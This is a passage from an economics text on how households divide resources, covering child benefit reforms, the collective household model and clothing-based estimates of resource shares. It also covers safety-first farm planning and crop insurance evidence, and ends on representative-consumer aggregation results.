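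A good test needs income to move from one spouse to the other for reasons outside the couple's control. Comparing couples in which the wife earns a lot with couples in which she earns little isn't enough, because women who earn more often work longer hours and may need more clothes for work, however the couple decides what to buy.

### From the wallet to the purse

Britain provided such a case in the late 1970s. Much of the state's support for children had come as a tax allowance, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay. Child benefit began in April 1977 as a cash payment to mothers, and the government phased out the tax allowance over the next two years.

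Lundberg, Pollak and Wales studied the change in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (1997), using the Family Expenditure Survey, which records spending on men's, women's and children's clothing separately. As the money moved to mothers, spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's. If couples pooled their income, it should not have mattered which spouse received the money.

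In a follow-up study, Hotchkiss (2005) found that spending on women's clothing also rose relative to men's among couples without children, whom the reform didn't affect. Something else, such as fashion or women's growing employment, may therefore explain part of the original result. Hotchkiss considered several explanations and concluded that none could rule out either bargaining or pooling.

Ward-Batts (2008), in *Out of the Wallet and into the Purse*, re-examined the reform using data on individual households instead of the grouped data Lundberg and colleagues had used, and covered a much wider range of goods. Mothers and children gained at fathers' expense, and childless couples showed no similar shifts. The working-paper version lists men's clothing, children's clothing and men's tobacco among the goods whose share of spending changed. The result for childless couples conflicts with that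 of Lundberg and colleagues, but Ward-Batts had more detailed data, and a general change in fashion or smoking should have shown up in those couples too.

In 2003 the British government split tax credit payments between partners, which again moved money from fathers to mothers. Fisher (2014), in *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption*, found that low-income couples then spent more on goods for children. The fashions of the 1970s are unlikely to explain both results.

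### Half of an extra pound on alcohol

Blow, Walker and Zhu (2007), in *Who Benefits from Child Benefit?*, found that parents spent extra child benefit mostly on themselves, although the earlier studies had made it seem obvious that the benefit helps children. The paper used the same survey for 1980 to 2000, when mothers already received the benefit in 99 per cent of couples. The benefit's real value varied a good deal because inflation eroded it between increases and governments sometimes raised it sharply, as in 1991 and 1999. The table compares the estimated effects of an extra £1 of child benefit and an extra £1 of other spending money for one-child families not on means-tested benefits.

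| Extra spending on | Couples: £1 of child benefit | Couples: £1 of other money | Lone parents: £1 of child benefit | Lone parents: £1 of other money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's clothing | 1p | 2p | 15p | 3p |
| Women's clothing | 21p | 4p | 71p | 6p |
| Men's clothing | 20p | 3p | 7p | 1p |
| Food | −19p | 8p | −10p | 7p |
| Alcohol | 49p | 3p | 21p | 2p |
| Tobacco | −1p | 0p | 1p | 0p |

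The 49p for alcohol is the most striking number, though its 95 per cent range runs from about 27p to 71p. It measures how much couples' spending on alcohol changed when the benefit changed by £1, so it also implies that they spent 49p less on alcohol when the benefit fell by £1. It doesn't mean that half of all child benefit went on drink.

Blow and colleagues then separated predictable changes in the benefit, caused by inflation, from surprises caused by new policy. Only the surprises had this effect. The researchers infer that parents keep spending on their children steady and absorb the shocks themselves, which would make the spending on drink a sign of parental altruism. This fits the figures for couples, whose spending on children's clothing hardly moved.

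The results for lone parents also make the earlier studies harder to interpret. A lone mother has no partner to bargain with, but £1 of child benefit still raised her spending on women's clothing by much more than £1 of other money did. So a household can treat two sources of income differently without any bargaining between its members. One possible reason is the benefit's label. Peter Kooreman found that Dutch parents spent more of their child benefit than of other income on children's clothes, and suggested that the word "child" encouraged them to. The British reform changed the label as well as the recipient, because it replaced a tax allowance with a payment that had "child" in its name. The new label could explain higher spending on children's clothes, but it doesn't explain why spending on women's clothing rose relative to spending on men's.

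### Two utility functions and one budget

In 1988 Pierre-André Chiappori proposed the collective household model, which gives each partner their own utility function. Its only assumption about their bargaining is that the result is Pareto efficient.

Suppose Fay likes to spend 10 per cent of her money on clothes and George 5 per cent. Write c for clothes and o for everything else, and for now suppose they share nothing. Their utilities are

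u₁ = 0.1 ln c₁ + 0.9 ln o₁ for Fay, and
u₂ = 0.05 ln c₂ + 0.95 ln o₂ for George.

The couple's choice then solves

maximise μu₁ + (1−μ)u₂ subject to c₁ + o₁ + c₂ + o₂ = 400,

where μ is a number between 0 and 1. With these utilities, Fay ends up with the fraction μ of the budget. If μ is 0.4 she has £160, of which £16 goes on clothes, and George has £240, of which £12 does.

They could reach the same result by first giving Fay £160 and George £240, then each spending their share as they like. Fay's resource share, the fraction of the household's spending she controls, is 40 per cent. This is Samuelson's sharing rule again, except that μ may now depend on prices, wages, or who receives child benefit. Suppose that moving £20 of benefit to Fay raises μ to 0.45. Her clothes budget rises to £18 and George's falls to £11, although the couple still has £400. If μ stays at 0.4 whatever happens, moving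 the benefit doesn't change their purchases, and the model becomes unitary.

The model allows Fay and George to care about each other. Chiappori and Meghir (2014), in *Intra-household Welfare*, show that any efficient outcome for partners who care about each other's wellbeing also maximises a weighted sum of their separate utilities. If George loves Fay, her utility can have a higher weight in that sum.

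Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010) show in *The Economics of the Family* that a model in which the weight μ can move still makes testable predictions. Some influences, such as divorce law, may affect μ without changing the couple's budget or tastes. Because these influences all act through the same μ, the ratio between the changes in spending on any two goods must be the same for each influence. In the example, the benefit change adds £2 to women's clothing and takes £1 from men's. If a small change in divorce law then adds £1 to women's clothing, it must take about 50p from men's.

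### What clothes show about shares

Surveys record who a household's clothes were bought for, though they rarely record who ate its food. *Gender Inequality in Expenditure* (Blundell, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) uses the clothing data to estimate resource shares in Britain.

Simply adding up each partner's clothing wouldn't work, because women may like clothes more than men do. The method relies instead on how clothing responds as budgets grow. Suppose the fraction of her own money that a woman spends on clothes is α + β ln(her budget). If she commands a share η of a household budget y, her clothing takes up this fraction of the household's budget:

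η(α + β ln(ηy)).

This fraction rises by ηβ for each unit increase in ln y. A smaller share η therefore makes the line flatter, while a general fondness for clothes changes only α, not the slope.

Single people provide the missing comparison because they control their whole budgets. Blundell and colleagues found that the slope for single women was 1.8 times the slope for single men. If the ratio in couples is also 1.8, the partners have equal shares. If it is 1.2, the woman controls two-thirds (1.2/1.8) as much as the man, or 40 per cent of the couple's budget.

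The calculation assumes that if partners shared equally, the ratio of women's slope to men's would be the same in couples as among single people. It also assumes that a woman's share doesn't depend on how much the couple spends. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2026) report in *Individual-Level Inequality* that the wife's share rises with total spending among older Dutch couples, which is some evidence against the second assumption. If the same were true in Britain, spending on women's clothing would rise faster for that reason alone, and the method would overstate women's share.

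Blundell and colleagues estimate that women in childless couples commanded about 37 per cent of adult spending in 1978 and 51 per cent in 2019. For women in couples with children, the shares were about 40 and 50 per cent. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Couples | 1978–1995 | 1995–2007 | 2007–2019 | 1978–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without children | 10.9 (3.0) | −3.8 (3.6) | 6.3 (9.3) | 13.4 (8.3) |
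| With children | −0.1 (4.1) | 0.6 (4.3) | 11.4 (11.3) | 11.9 (10.3) |

The only clear change is the early rise for women without children. Mothers' shares may not have risen. The later estimates are imprecise because the clothing slopes shrank in the last decade of the data. The method would fail for Fay and George because each spends a constant fraction on clothes, so both slopes are zero.

Improvements in women's wages, education and other measured characteristics explain almost none of the early rise. Blundell and colleagues suggest that life as a single woman without children had become more attractive, as the pay gap narrowed and access to abortion improved, and that this strengthened women's position within couples. Mothers gained less from these changes because children usually stay with their mother after a separation. Their explanation is plausible, but they don't test it directly.

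The estimates also change measures of British inequality over time. Blundell and colleagues compare the income of someone four-fifths of the way up the distribution with that of someone one-fifth of the way up. If partners share equally, this ratio rose from about 1.9 in the late 1970s to 2.2 in the early 2000s. With the estimated shares, it rose from about 2.2 to 2.4. Inequality between individuals was therefore higher throughout than inequality between households, but it grew less, by about 0.2 rather than 0.3. The whole difference came from childless couples.

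### Poor people in households that aren't poor

Official poverty statistics usually assume that everyone in a household is equally well off. Cherchye and colleagues review studies that estimate each member's share instead. In Malawi, 91 per cent of people fall below $2 a day if households are assumed to share equally. With estimated shares, the poverty rate is about 60 per cent for men, 85 per cent for women and more than 95 per cent for children. In the United States, 11 per cent of childless couples are poor by the household measure, but 15 to 18 per cent of the people in such couples are poor when measured individually, and more of them are women than men.

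The household measure overstated poverty among Malawian men and understated it among children. The figures for children also depend on how much less the analyst assumes a child needs than an adult, which clothing data can't determine.

Shared goods cause a further difficulty. Dutch couples with children in 2009 spent about €303 a month on private goods for the wife and €311 for the husband, but about €2,300 on children and things the whole family used. Suppose Fay mainly wants a warm house, George mainly wants things for himself, and their utilities are now

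u₁ = 0.2 ln x₁ + 0.8 ln Q and u₂ = 0.8 ln x₂ + 0.2 ln Q,

where x is private spending and Q is heating. With equal weights, they spend £200 on heating, £40 on Fay and £160 on George. Fay has a fifth of the private spending, but she hasn't lost out, because she got the warm house she wanted.

Economists can correct for this by giving each partner a personal price for the shared good, called a Lindahl price, equal to the value that partner places on one more pound's worth of it. Here that is 80p for Fay and 20p for George. At these prices, the heating adds £160 to Fay's consumption and £40 to George's, so each has £200 in total. Blundell and colleagues allow for sharing but assume that both partners face the same internal prices, so their estimates don't include this correction. The estimates also leave out free time, which can make up for a smaller share of the money.

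### Men's and women's plots in Burkina Faso

All these estimates assume that couples don't waste resources. This can be checked in Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives in many households farm separate plots. The first bag of fertiliser on a plot usually adds more to the harvest than the tenth. If one more bag would add 30 kilos of grain on the wife's plot and only 10 on the husband's, the household should move a bag from his plot to hers. She could give him 15 of the extra 30 kilos in return, and both would gain.

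Christopher Udry tested this in *Gender, Agricultural Production, and the Theory of the Household* (1996). He compared plots that members of the same household had planted with the same crop in the same year. Women's plots had significantly lower yields than similar plots farmed by men, because men's plots received more labour and fertiliser per acre. Udry estimated that households lost about 6 per cent of their output by dividing these inputs badly.

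One explanation is that the wife can't make a binding promise to hand over the 15 kilos. Another is that a husband who lets her control more of the harvest may lose influence over how the family spends it. In both cases the couple gives up grain because of a conflict over who will control it, and the collective model leaves out this kind of loss.

Later studies narrowed the finding but did not overturn it. Richard Akresh, in *Understanding Pareto Inefficient Intrahousehold Allocations* (2005), found similar inefficiency near Udry's villages but not in the rest of the country, and less of it where rains had been poor. Harounan Kazianga and Zaki Wahhaj, in *Gender, Social Norms, and Household Production in Burkina Faso* (2013), found that the household head's plots had higher yields than everyone else's, while those of other men and women had similar yields. They argue that custom obliges the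 head to spend some of his harvest on the whole family, which gives relatives a reason to work on his land. The apparent gap between men and women may therefore be partly a gap between household heads and everyone else.

Cherchye and colleagues defend the efficiency assumption. They cite a 2019 study by Marcos Rangel and Duncan Thomas, which found evidence that farm households in Burkina Faso allocate consumption efficiently, and a recent study of Kenyan couples, whose spending fits a cooperative model better than one of separate, self-interested choices. They think departures from efficiency are usually modest, but acknowledge that few studies compare the two kinds of model directly.

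Udry's finding and Rangel and Thomas's can both be right, because a couple may use fertiliser inefficiently and then divide its spending efficiently. British couples seldom run separate farms, so Udry's result isn't a strong reason to reject the British shares. It is a better reason to doubt the model when partners control separate land or businesses. The same problem arises on a larger scale when economists ask whether a whole village shares efficiently.

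### Power and desert

The sum μu₁ + (1−μ)u₂ has the same form as the planner's weighted sum for Anna and Ben, but Chiappori and Meghir interpret μ as Fay's power rather than the weight her wellbeing deserves. If μ is 0, she has no say, and if it is close to 1, she gets her way. Higher relative wages, more protective divorce laws and a shortage of women in the local marriage market can all increase a wife's power without making her wellbeing matter more.

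An analyst who uses μ as a welfare weight anyway gets odd results. In the example without shared goods, the benefit change moves Fay from £160 to £180 and George from £240 to £220. This lowers social welfare under the old weight of 0.4, for which £160 and £240 is the best split, but raises it under the new weight of 0.45. An analyst who always uses the couple's current weight will approve of any efficient split, even one that leaves Fay with almost nothing. If a new law made it harder for wives to leave, their losses would grow, and the analyst would have to give those losses less weight.

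It makes more sense to use μ to predict how a couple will divide its money, and to choose welfare weights separately when judging the result. With the utilities in that example, £200 each is the better split under equal weights, and the benefit change is an improvement. As with Anna and Ben, though, equal weights aren't neutral.

Economists who treat a couple as one unit can adopt the couple's bargaining weights without noticing. Apps and Rees call it "dissonance" when a policymaker and a household disagree about how to divide resources among the household's members. Analysts of tax policy often ignore how couples divide resources, but this is safe only under conditions that rule out such disagreement.

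Compensation raises the same problem. Suppose a reform costs Fay £40 a week, and the government makes up for it by paying George £40. The couple has £400 again, enough to leave both as well off as before. But if the change lowers μ from 0.4 to 0.35, Fay's share falls from £160 to £140. Browning and colleagues point out that giving a household enough money to compensate both partners doesn't ensure that both end up as well off as before.

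We can't treat μ as an ethical weight, because a value of 0.4 could reflect Fay's generosity or her lack of anywhere else to go, and the couple's purchases at any one time can't show which. An official still has good reason to be cautious about interfering with how Fay and George divide their money. Fay may take less because she loves George, or because he does more of the housework, and "correcting" the split would then override something they both want.

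In an American study that Cherchye and colleagues review, wives' share of household resources rose where divorce laws or the local balance of men and women gave them better alternatives to their marriage. If wives had been taking less purely out of generosity, there would be little reason to expect a better divorce law to change their share.

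## A farm family: food security and safety before income

Fay and George only had to decide how to spend their £400 a week. A farm family also has to decide what to plant, and the harvest may have to provide its income, its food and next year's seed. Udry's findings in Burkina Faso cast doubt on whether a husband and wife farm as a single unit, but most farm models still treat the family as one decision-maker. In some models that decision-maker seeks the highest profit, while in others it first makes sure the family will have enough to eat.

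### When a family can plant for profit alone

The standard farm household model gives a family T days to divide between work and free time. With one crop, its problem is to

maximise u(f, g, r) subject to pf + g + wr = wT + [pq(L) − wL].

Here f is the food the family eats, g is its spending on everything else, and r is its days of free time. L is the days of work done on the farm by the family or hired workers, and q(L) is the harvest. Food costs p and a day's labour costs w.

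The term in square brackets is the farm's profit. A higher profit lets the family have more of whatever it likes, so it does best to maximise profit first and then decide how to spend the money. Economists call this model separable because the family's tastes have no effect on what it plants. A family that loves yams can grow vanilla if vanilla pays better, and buy its yams at the market.

This works only if the family can buy and sell everything at the going price. Suppose the wage is 10 a day, but there is nobody to hire and no paid work nearby. A family with five idle adults may keep weeding until another day's work adds only 4 to the harvest, while a widow farming alone may stop when another day would still add 15. To maximise profit, both would have to stop when another day adds 10. Food markets can cause the same problem. If a yam costs 3 to buy but sells for only 2, growing yams to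 eat can be worthwhile even when growing them to sell isn't.

A family without credit can buy only as much fertiliser as its savings allow, and it may need those savings for food before the harvest. If the family has no insurance, a failed cash crop leaves it with less to eat, so how much it fears hunger affects what it plants.

Delforce's *A Programming Model of Tongan Smallholder Agriculture* (1990) tried the separable model first, using surveys of nearly 120 Tongan households. The most profitable plan was to grow as many yams and tomatoes as the market could absorb and put vanilla on 52.5 per cent of the cropped land. In practice, vanilla covered about 9 per cent, and the most common crop was cassava, which wasn't in the plan.

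Delforce suggested that the gap arose because nearly all rural Tongans want to grow their own staple foods, crops often fail, and farmers don't know at planting time what prices they will get. An adviser who took the plan as a recommendation would have told these families to replace their cassava with an export crop and buy food with whatever it sold for.

### Rules that put safety first

Suppose a family has one plot and two crops. The food crop yields 60 every year. The cash crop yields 130 in a good year (probability 0.7) and 20 in a bad year (probability 0.3). The family needs 45 to get by. If it puts a share s of its land under the cash crop, it gets 60 + 70s in a good year and 60 − 40s in a bad one, or 60 + 37s on average.

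| What the family does | Land under cash crop | Good year | Bad year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants only the food crop | 0% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Maximises expected income | 100% | 130 | 20 | 97 |
| Maximises the expected logarithm of income | 79% | 115.5 | 28.3 | 89.3 |
| Requires 45 in every year | 37.5% | 86.3 | 45 | 73.9 |

A family that maximises expected income has less than half of what it needs in three years out of ten. A family with logarithmic utility is more careful but still has only 28 in a bad year, because the logarithmic function has no threshold at 45, the level below which the family goes hungry.

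In 1952 A. D. Roy proposed a rule that does use such a point. If y is income and d is the disaster level, the family should

minimise P(y < d).

With d at 45, this probability is zero for any plan with up to 37.5 per cent of the land under the cash crop, so Roy's rule gives no basis for choosing among them. Following the rule can also mean taking a gamble. If the family needed 70, the food crop alone would fall short every year, so the rule would require at least 14.3 per cent of the land to be under the cash crop. All plans that meet this minimum rank equally under the rule, whether they leave the family with 54 in a bad year or 20.

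A chance constraint sets a limit, α, on the probability of disaster and then pursues income:

maximise E[y] subject to P(y < d) ≤ α.

If the family tolerates a 29 per cent chance of falling below 45, it can plant at most 37.5 per cent of its land with the cash crop. If it tolerates 30 per cent, it plants only the cash crop. Real harvests have more than two possible sizes, so the jump would usually be smaller, but the constraint still limits only the probability of a shortfall, not its size.

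Lexicographic goals are ranked in strict order, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. The family first makes its worst shortfall as small as it can, and considers income only when choosing among plans that do equally well on that. This again gives 37.5 per cent, and the family would not plant more for any amount of extra income in good years.

Goal programming allows a trade-off. The modeller sets several targets and solves

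minimise w₁n₁ + … + w_k n_k,

where each n is the amount by which the plan misses a target and each w is the weight on missing it. Suppose the targets are 45 in a bad year and 97 on average. Planting 37.5 per cent of the cash crop misses the income target by 23.1, while planting only the cash crop misses the safety target by 25. With equal weights the family plants 37.5 per cent. If the modeller raises the weight on income by a tenth, the best plan is all cash crop.

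Under what economists call a safety-first rule, a farmer limits the chance of disaster before pursuing income. In *Analytical Tools in Production Economics*, Ortmann recommends such rules mainly for farmers who face a high risk of disaster or have few reserves to get them through a poor year.

### Whose goals, and who sets the targets

Flinn, Jayasuriya and Knight (1980), in *Incorporating Multiple Objectives In Planning Models Of Low-Resource Farmers*, modelled a Filipino tenant farmer who is short of both land and cash. They used goal programming to find the plans that came closest to meeting his household's several goals. They warned that defining those goals accurately is a challenge when the method is used on real farms.

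In an Ethiopian example, Seitz and La Torre's *Modelling Investment Optimization on Smallholder Farms through Multi-criteria Decision Approaches* (2014) looked for the best mix of grains on one hectare. Minimising the variability of returns gave 81 per cent oats and 19 per cent wheat. Setting targets for both return and variability gave 98 per cent millet, and setting separate targets for recent and earlier years gave 78 per cent maize. Seitz and La Torre chose the targets to illustrate the method, so none of these plans is serious advice, but a family given all three could not tell which was meant for people like them.

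Delforce's second model of Tonga set a more definite goal, requiring the family to grow a fixed amount of food energy from staple crops. Delforce varied how many years, out of six with different weather, the family had to meet this target. Each extra year of security reduced the family's expected income. When the family had to meet the target in all six years, vanilla fell to about 30 per cent of the cropped land, and taro, plantain and sweet potato took up more of it.

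This plan looks more like a Tongan farm, partly because Delforce added rules to reproduce the local diet, such as a 40 per cent limit on the energy that any one staple could supply. Adding the risks of cash crops was more informative. A family with ordinary aversion to risk would still choose the plan with the highest expected income among those that met its food target. Wanting to grow enough food and disliking an uncertain income are therefore separate objectives, and in this model only the first made much difference to the crops. However, the yield risks were one expert's estimates, and in an earlier version that included kava and peanuts, the preferred plan did give up some income for safety.

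*Optimising risk and income under climate variability in Northern Ghana* (Ahiamadia, 2024) models farm families whose own harvest must provide a minimum of calories and protein. Subject to that constraint, the model balances maximising income against minimising its variance. Ahiamadia divided 406 households into three groups by wealth and gave each group its own weight on avoiding risk.

Ahiamadia based those weights on how the households had coped with drought or flood. The study treated selling crops or livestock, or using savings, as a sign that a household would take risks for income. It treated praying, eating less, relying on relatives or doing nothing as a preference for low risk. The weight on avoiding risk was the share of households whose responses showed this preference, which was 61.5 per cent for the best-off group, 69.1 per cent for the middle group and 88.9 per cent for the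 poorest.

The weights are hard to accept as a measure of what these families want. A household that did nothing after a drought may have had nothing to sell. The poorest group had nine households, so its weight of 88.9 per cent represents only eight families. The recommended plan for the best-off group was 2.16 hectares of rice, 0.98 of sorghum and 0.36 of groundnuts. In the survey, these households grew an average of 2.4 hectares of maize and no sorghum. The plan might still be good advice, but only if the weights represent the families' own priorities, and the crops they grew give little sign of this.

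### Are these goals utility under another name?

Many economists would say that none of this requires a new theory, because if a family cares about both food security and income, the modeller can put both into its utility function. Roy's rule of minimising the chance of disaster is the same as maximising expected utility when utility is 1 at or above d and 0 below it. Goal programming with fixed weights also amounts to maximising a utility function made of straight-line segments.

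An ordinary utility function can reproduce the plan of the family that requires 45 in every year. Economists often write the utility of income as y^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where a higher ρ, called relative risk aversion, means that extra income loses its value faster. Logarithmic utility corresponds to ρ = 1. A family with ρ of about 2.16 also plants 37.5 per cent cash crop, so we can't tell from one year's planting whether a family maximises this utility or requires 45 in every year.

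The two families would respond differently to a change in the weather. If bad years become half as common, the family with ρ = 2.16 raises its cash crop to 61 per cent, while the family that insists on at least 45 stays at 37.5 per cent. A modeller can reproduce the second family's choice with a utility function that is much steeper below 45. With the original odds, each unit of shortfall has to count about four times as much as a unit of income above 45 to keep the family at 37.5 per cent. If bad years come once in a century, each unit of shortfall has to count 173 times as much, and this ratio grows without limit as bad years become rarer.

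No utility function can represent strictly lexicographic preferences. Gérard Debreu proved this in 1954 for a person who always prefers more of one good and considers a second good only to break ties. Each amount of the first good would need a separate interval of numbers, and the number line doesn't have room for that many. These preferences break the condition that vanishingly small changes shouldn't reverse a ranking.

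Few families are likely to have such preferences, though. A family that would give up any amount of income to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of falling below 45 could hardly justify walking to market, because even that carries a small risk. For most families, "food first" probably means that avoiding hunger matters a great deal, and a steep utility function describes that well enough to predict what they will plant.

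The steep function is less satisfactory as a guide to what would be good for the family. It implies that the family would accept a hungry season for enough extra income, and an analyst could use that amount to conclude that a risky new seed is worthwhile because its gains in good years outweigh its losses in bad ones. If the family has never faced that choice, the crops it has grown are no evidence that it would agree. Khan and Rehman, reviewing the use of these methods in farm planning, note the view in earlier studies that multiple objectives are the norm. Keeping the goals separate at least lets the family see what it would be giving up.

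Herbert Simon raised a different objection to utility maximisation in the 1950s. He argued that people can't compare every option, so they set a standard for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it, which he called satisficing.

Suppose two families both want at least 45 in a bad year and at least 65 on average, and both change their planting in steps of 10 per cent. One starts with only the food crop and stops at 20 per cent cash crop, which gives 52 in a bad year and 67.4 on average. The other starts with only the cash crop and cuts it back to 30 per cent, which gives 48 in a bad year and 71.1 on average. The families have the same land and goals but end up with different farms because they started with different crops.

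The usual reply is that both families are maximising once we count the time and trouble of searching. But to work out how much searching is worthwhile, a family would need to know roughly what it would find, which is a harder problem than choosing a crop. Unlike a fixed utility function over harvests, satisficing also predicts that last year's plan will affect this year's even when nothing else has changed. It is the stronger challenge of the two, although a modeller could explain some of the same behaviour by the cost of switching crops.

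Farm modellers have done little to settle the question. Van Wijk, Rufino and colleagues (2014) reviewed 126 models in *Farm Household Models to Analyse Food Security in a Changing Climate* and judged them weak on decision-making theory and risk analysis. Data are part of the problem. A more recent review, *Farm resilience to climatic risk*, found that only 5 per cent of studies of smallholders calibrated a crop, livestock or farm model against field observations.

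### What farmers plant when they have insurance

The family that requires 45 every year gives up 23.1 of the income it could expect from planting only the cash crop. A development agency might treat this caution as a harmful effect of poverty and try to remove it, or as the family's own priority and leave it alone.

Suppose a family that plants only the cash crop can buy insurance that pays 40 in a bad year, for an annual premium of 12, which equals the average payout. The family now gets 118 in a good year and 48 in a bad one, so it can plant all its land with the cash crop and still never fall below 45. Its average income rises from 73.9 to 97, even though its goal hasn't changed.

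Several studies suggest that real farmers are in this position. Cole, Giné and Vickery (2014), in *How Does Risk Management Influence Production Decisions*, gave rainfall insurance to a random selection of 1,479 Indian farmers. They promised the others a fixed payment equal to the insurance's estimated average payout, so that any difference between the groups would come from the protection, not the money. The main cash crops, castor and groundnut, had expected profits of nearly 3,000 rupees a hectare, while sorghum made a small loss but needed much less rain.

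About half of the farmers without insurance planted cash crops. Insurance raised the proportion by 6 percentage points, although total spending on farming hardly changed. The farmers made these decisions before they knew whether the insurance would pay out. The increase was 15 points among farmers who could read and close to zero among those who couldn't. Cole and colleagues suggest that less educated farmers may not have trusted or understood the policy.

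In *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, Karlan, Osei and colleagues randomly offered farmers in northern Ghana cash grants, rainfall insurance or both. Insurance led farmers to invest more and take more risks with their crops. Cole and colleagues, discussing the experiment, note that cash grants had no effect on investment. The risk of losing the money they invested held these farmers back more than a lack of money did.

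Other results are less encouraging. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 250 Indian villages to receive insurance, an early monsoon forecast or neither. The 2024 version of the study reports that insured farmers invested more but didn't change their crops. An evaluation in Senegal, summarised in 3ie's *Agricultural Insurance Evidence Program*, found no evidence that insurance increased investment, but it compared similar households instead of assigning insurance at random.

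In the Indian trial, farmers who had been too pessimistic about the monsoon became 16 per cent more likely to plant cash crops when the forecast brought good news, according to IGC's *How can better monsoon forecasts help farmers to adapt to climate change?* (2025). Some of what looks like caution is therefore a false belief about the weather. An economist who inferred these farmers' attitude to risk from their crops would have overestimated how cautious they were.

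Farmers who aren't poor can be cautious too. *The Yeoman's Portfolio* (Levin and Vidart, 2026) uses crop choices to estimate the risk aversion, ρ, of American farmers between 1889 and 1929, most of whom farmed for the market. The median county had a ρ of 3.23. In the two-crop example, a family with that ρ would plant only 25 per cent of its land with the cash crop, less than the family that insists on 45.

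But Levin and Vidart's estimates also rose during the volatile years around 1900 and fell during the boom of the 1910s, which suggests that they partly reflect farmers' circumstances. Ortmann warns that when modellers choose a risk-aversion figure to make a model's plans match real farms, the figure also reflects bad data, constraints missing from the model and any insurance the farmers already have. Neighbours who help each other after a bad harvest provide some of that insurance.

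The evidence that poverty makes farmers cautious is fairly strong. Cole and colleagues cite Jonathan Morduch, whose work suggests that Indian households near subsistence plant more of their land with safer varieties, and Stefan Dercon, who found that Tanzanian farmers with more savings and other liquid assets took more risks. A family with a full grain store can survive a bad year without insurance. Mark Rosenzweig and Hans Binswanger estimated that a large increase in the unpredictability of the monsoon (one standard deviation) would reduce the median Indian household's farm profits by 15 per cent, because it would take fewer risks.

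It therefore makes sense to respect the family's minimum without assuming that it would choose the same crops under better conditions. An agency that promotes the cash crop without offering protection is asking the family to accept hunger in three years out of ten. But if the agency leaves the family alone out of respect for its caution, it may be deferring to a choice the family made only because it had no insurer.

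Farmers who put safety first may still be reluctant to buy insurance. Casaburi and Willis, who studied the problem in Kenya, point out in *Time vs. State in Insurance* that with ordinary insurance farmers also have to pay months before they could receive anything. VoxDev's *Increasing crop insurance adoption among smallholder farmers* (2024) reports that when a company that bought the farmers' crops offered to deduct the premium at harvest instead, 72 per cent took the insurance, compared with 5 per cent of those who had to pay up front. Most of the farmers evidently wanted protection from risk.

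Rainfall insurance pays according to a nearby rain gauge, which may record enough rain in a year when a family's own crop fails. Suppose the policy fails to pay in one in five of the family's bad years, and the premium falls to 9.6 to match the lower average payout. A family that planted and insured only the cash crop would have just 10.4 left in a bad year without a payout, less than if it had no insurance. If it needed at least 45 every year, it could plant only 30 per cent of its land with the insured cash crop, compared with 37.5 per cent without insurance, so it would do better to turn the policy down.

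## A whole economy treated as one consumer

Many macroeconomic models use a single objective function for an entire country, as a farm model does for a family. The function belongs to an imagined representative consumer, whose purchases equal the total purchases of the population. Economists use this consumer to predict spending, and often to judge which policy is better.

In 1987 Robert Lucas used a representative consumer to ask how much economic growth is worth. His consumer maximises

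ln c₀ + 0.95 ln c₁ + 0.95² ln c₂ + …,

where each c is one year's consumption, starting now. If its consumption were growing by 3 per cent a year, this consumer would accept an immediate cut of 42 per cent in exchange for growth of 6 per cent. Real people might not take that deal, and a country's total spending doesn't directly show whether they would.

### Why macroeconomists wanted one consumer

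Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical relationships between a country's income, spending and prices could break down when policy changed, because people would adapt to the new policy. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2012) recount in *Aggregation without the aggravation?* how macroeconomists responded by building models from individuals' maximising behaviour. The first of these models had only one consumer.

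In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) adds a mathematical reason for treating an economy as one consumer. In an economy with one textbook consumer, supply equals demand at only one set of relative prices, and prices tend to return there after a disturbance. An economist can therefore change a tax in the model, find the new equilibrium and compare it with the old one. An economy with many different people may have several equilibria, and some may be unstable.

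### Two ways to get a representative consumer

Suppose bread and rice both cost £1. Hugh spends all his money on bread and Iris spends all of hers on rice. When Hugh has £80 and Iris has £20, the pair buys 80 units of bread and 20 of rice. If £60 then moves from Hugh to Iris, they buy 20 of bread and 80 of rice. They could have afforded either bundle both times, so as a pair they fail the weak axiom, Samuelson's consistency test for individuals, even though Hugh and Iris each pass it.

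William Gorman showed in 1953 that this can't happen if everyone spends an extra pound in the same way. Person i's purchases of each good then have the form

xᵢ = aᵢ + byᵢ,

where yᵢ is the person's income. The number aᵢ can differ between people, but b must be the same for everyone, and both may depend on prices. Total purchases are the sum of the a's plus b times total income, so it doesn't matter who has the money. If Hugh and Iris each spent a tenth of any extra income on bread, moving £60 from him to her would cut his spending on bread by £6 and raise hers by £6. The condition is demanding, because a billionaire and a student would have to divide an extra pound identically between rent, food and savings.

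Samuelson's 1956 condition puts no such limit on tastes. It extends his idea of a family consensus to a whole country. Whenever prices or total income change, somebody must redistribute income to maximise a social welfare function. The representative consumer then ranks outcomes as that function does. But no government adjusts everyone's income every time prices change, and an economy is unlikely to meet the condition by chance. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, cites a proof that a typical rule for dividing income isn't optimal for any social welfare function.

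Hugh and Iris would also behave like one consumer if their shares of total income never changed. Both have homothetic preferences, meaning they divide their budgets between goods in proportions that don't depend on how much they have. With fixed shares of 80 and 20 per cent, the pair always spends 80 per cent of its money on bread.

A representative consumer that predicts total purchases may still be a poor guide to welfare. *Revealed Preference and Aggregation* (Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues, 2015) calls a representative "positive" if it only predicts purchases and "normative" if its preferences also form a social welfare function. Gorman described the merely positive representative as "rather an odd chap", who might well be radiantly happy while the people he represents are miserable.

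### What survives when economists add people up

In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied how much economists can infer about total demand if they know only that each person is a textbook utility maximiser. In their models, people own some goods and trade them. A person's excess demand for bread is the amount they want minus the amount they already have.

Three properties of individual excess demand carry over to the total. It doesn't jump when prices change slightly, it stays the same when every price doubles, and the goods people want to buy are worth as much as the goods they want to sell. Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu proved that no other general property carries over. For any pattern with these three properties, however erratic, some population of ordinary consumers would produce it, as long as no price is too close to zero.

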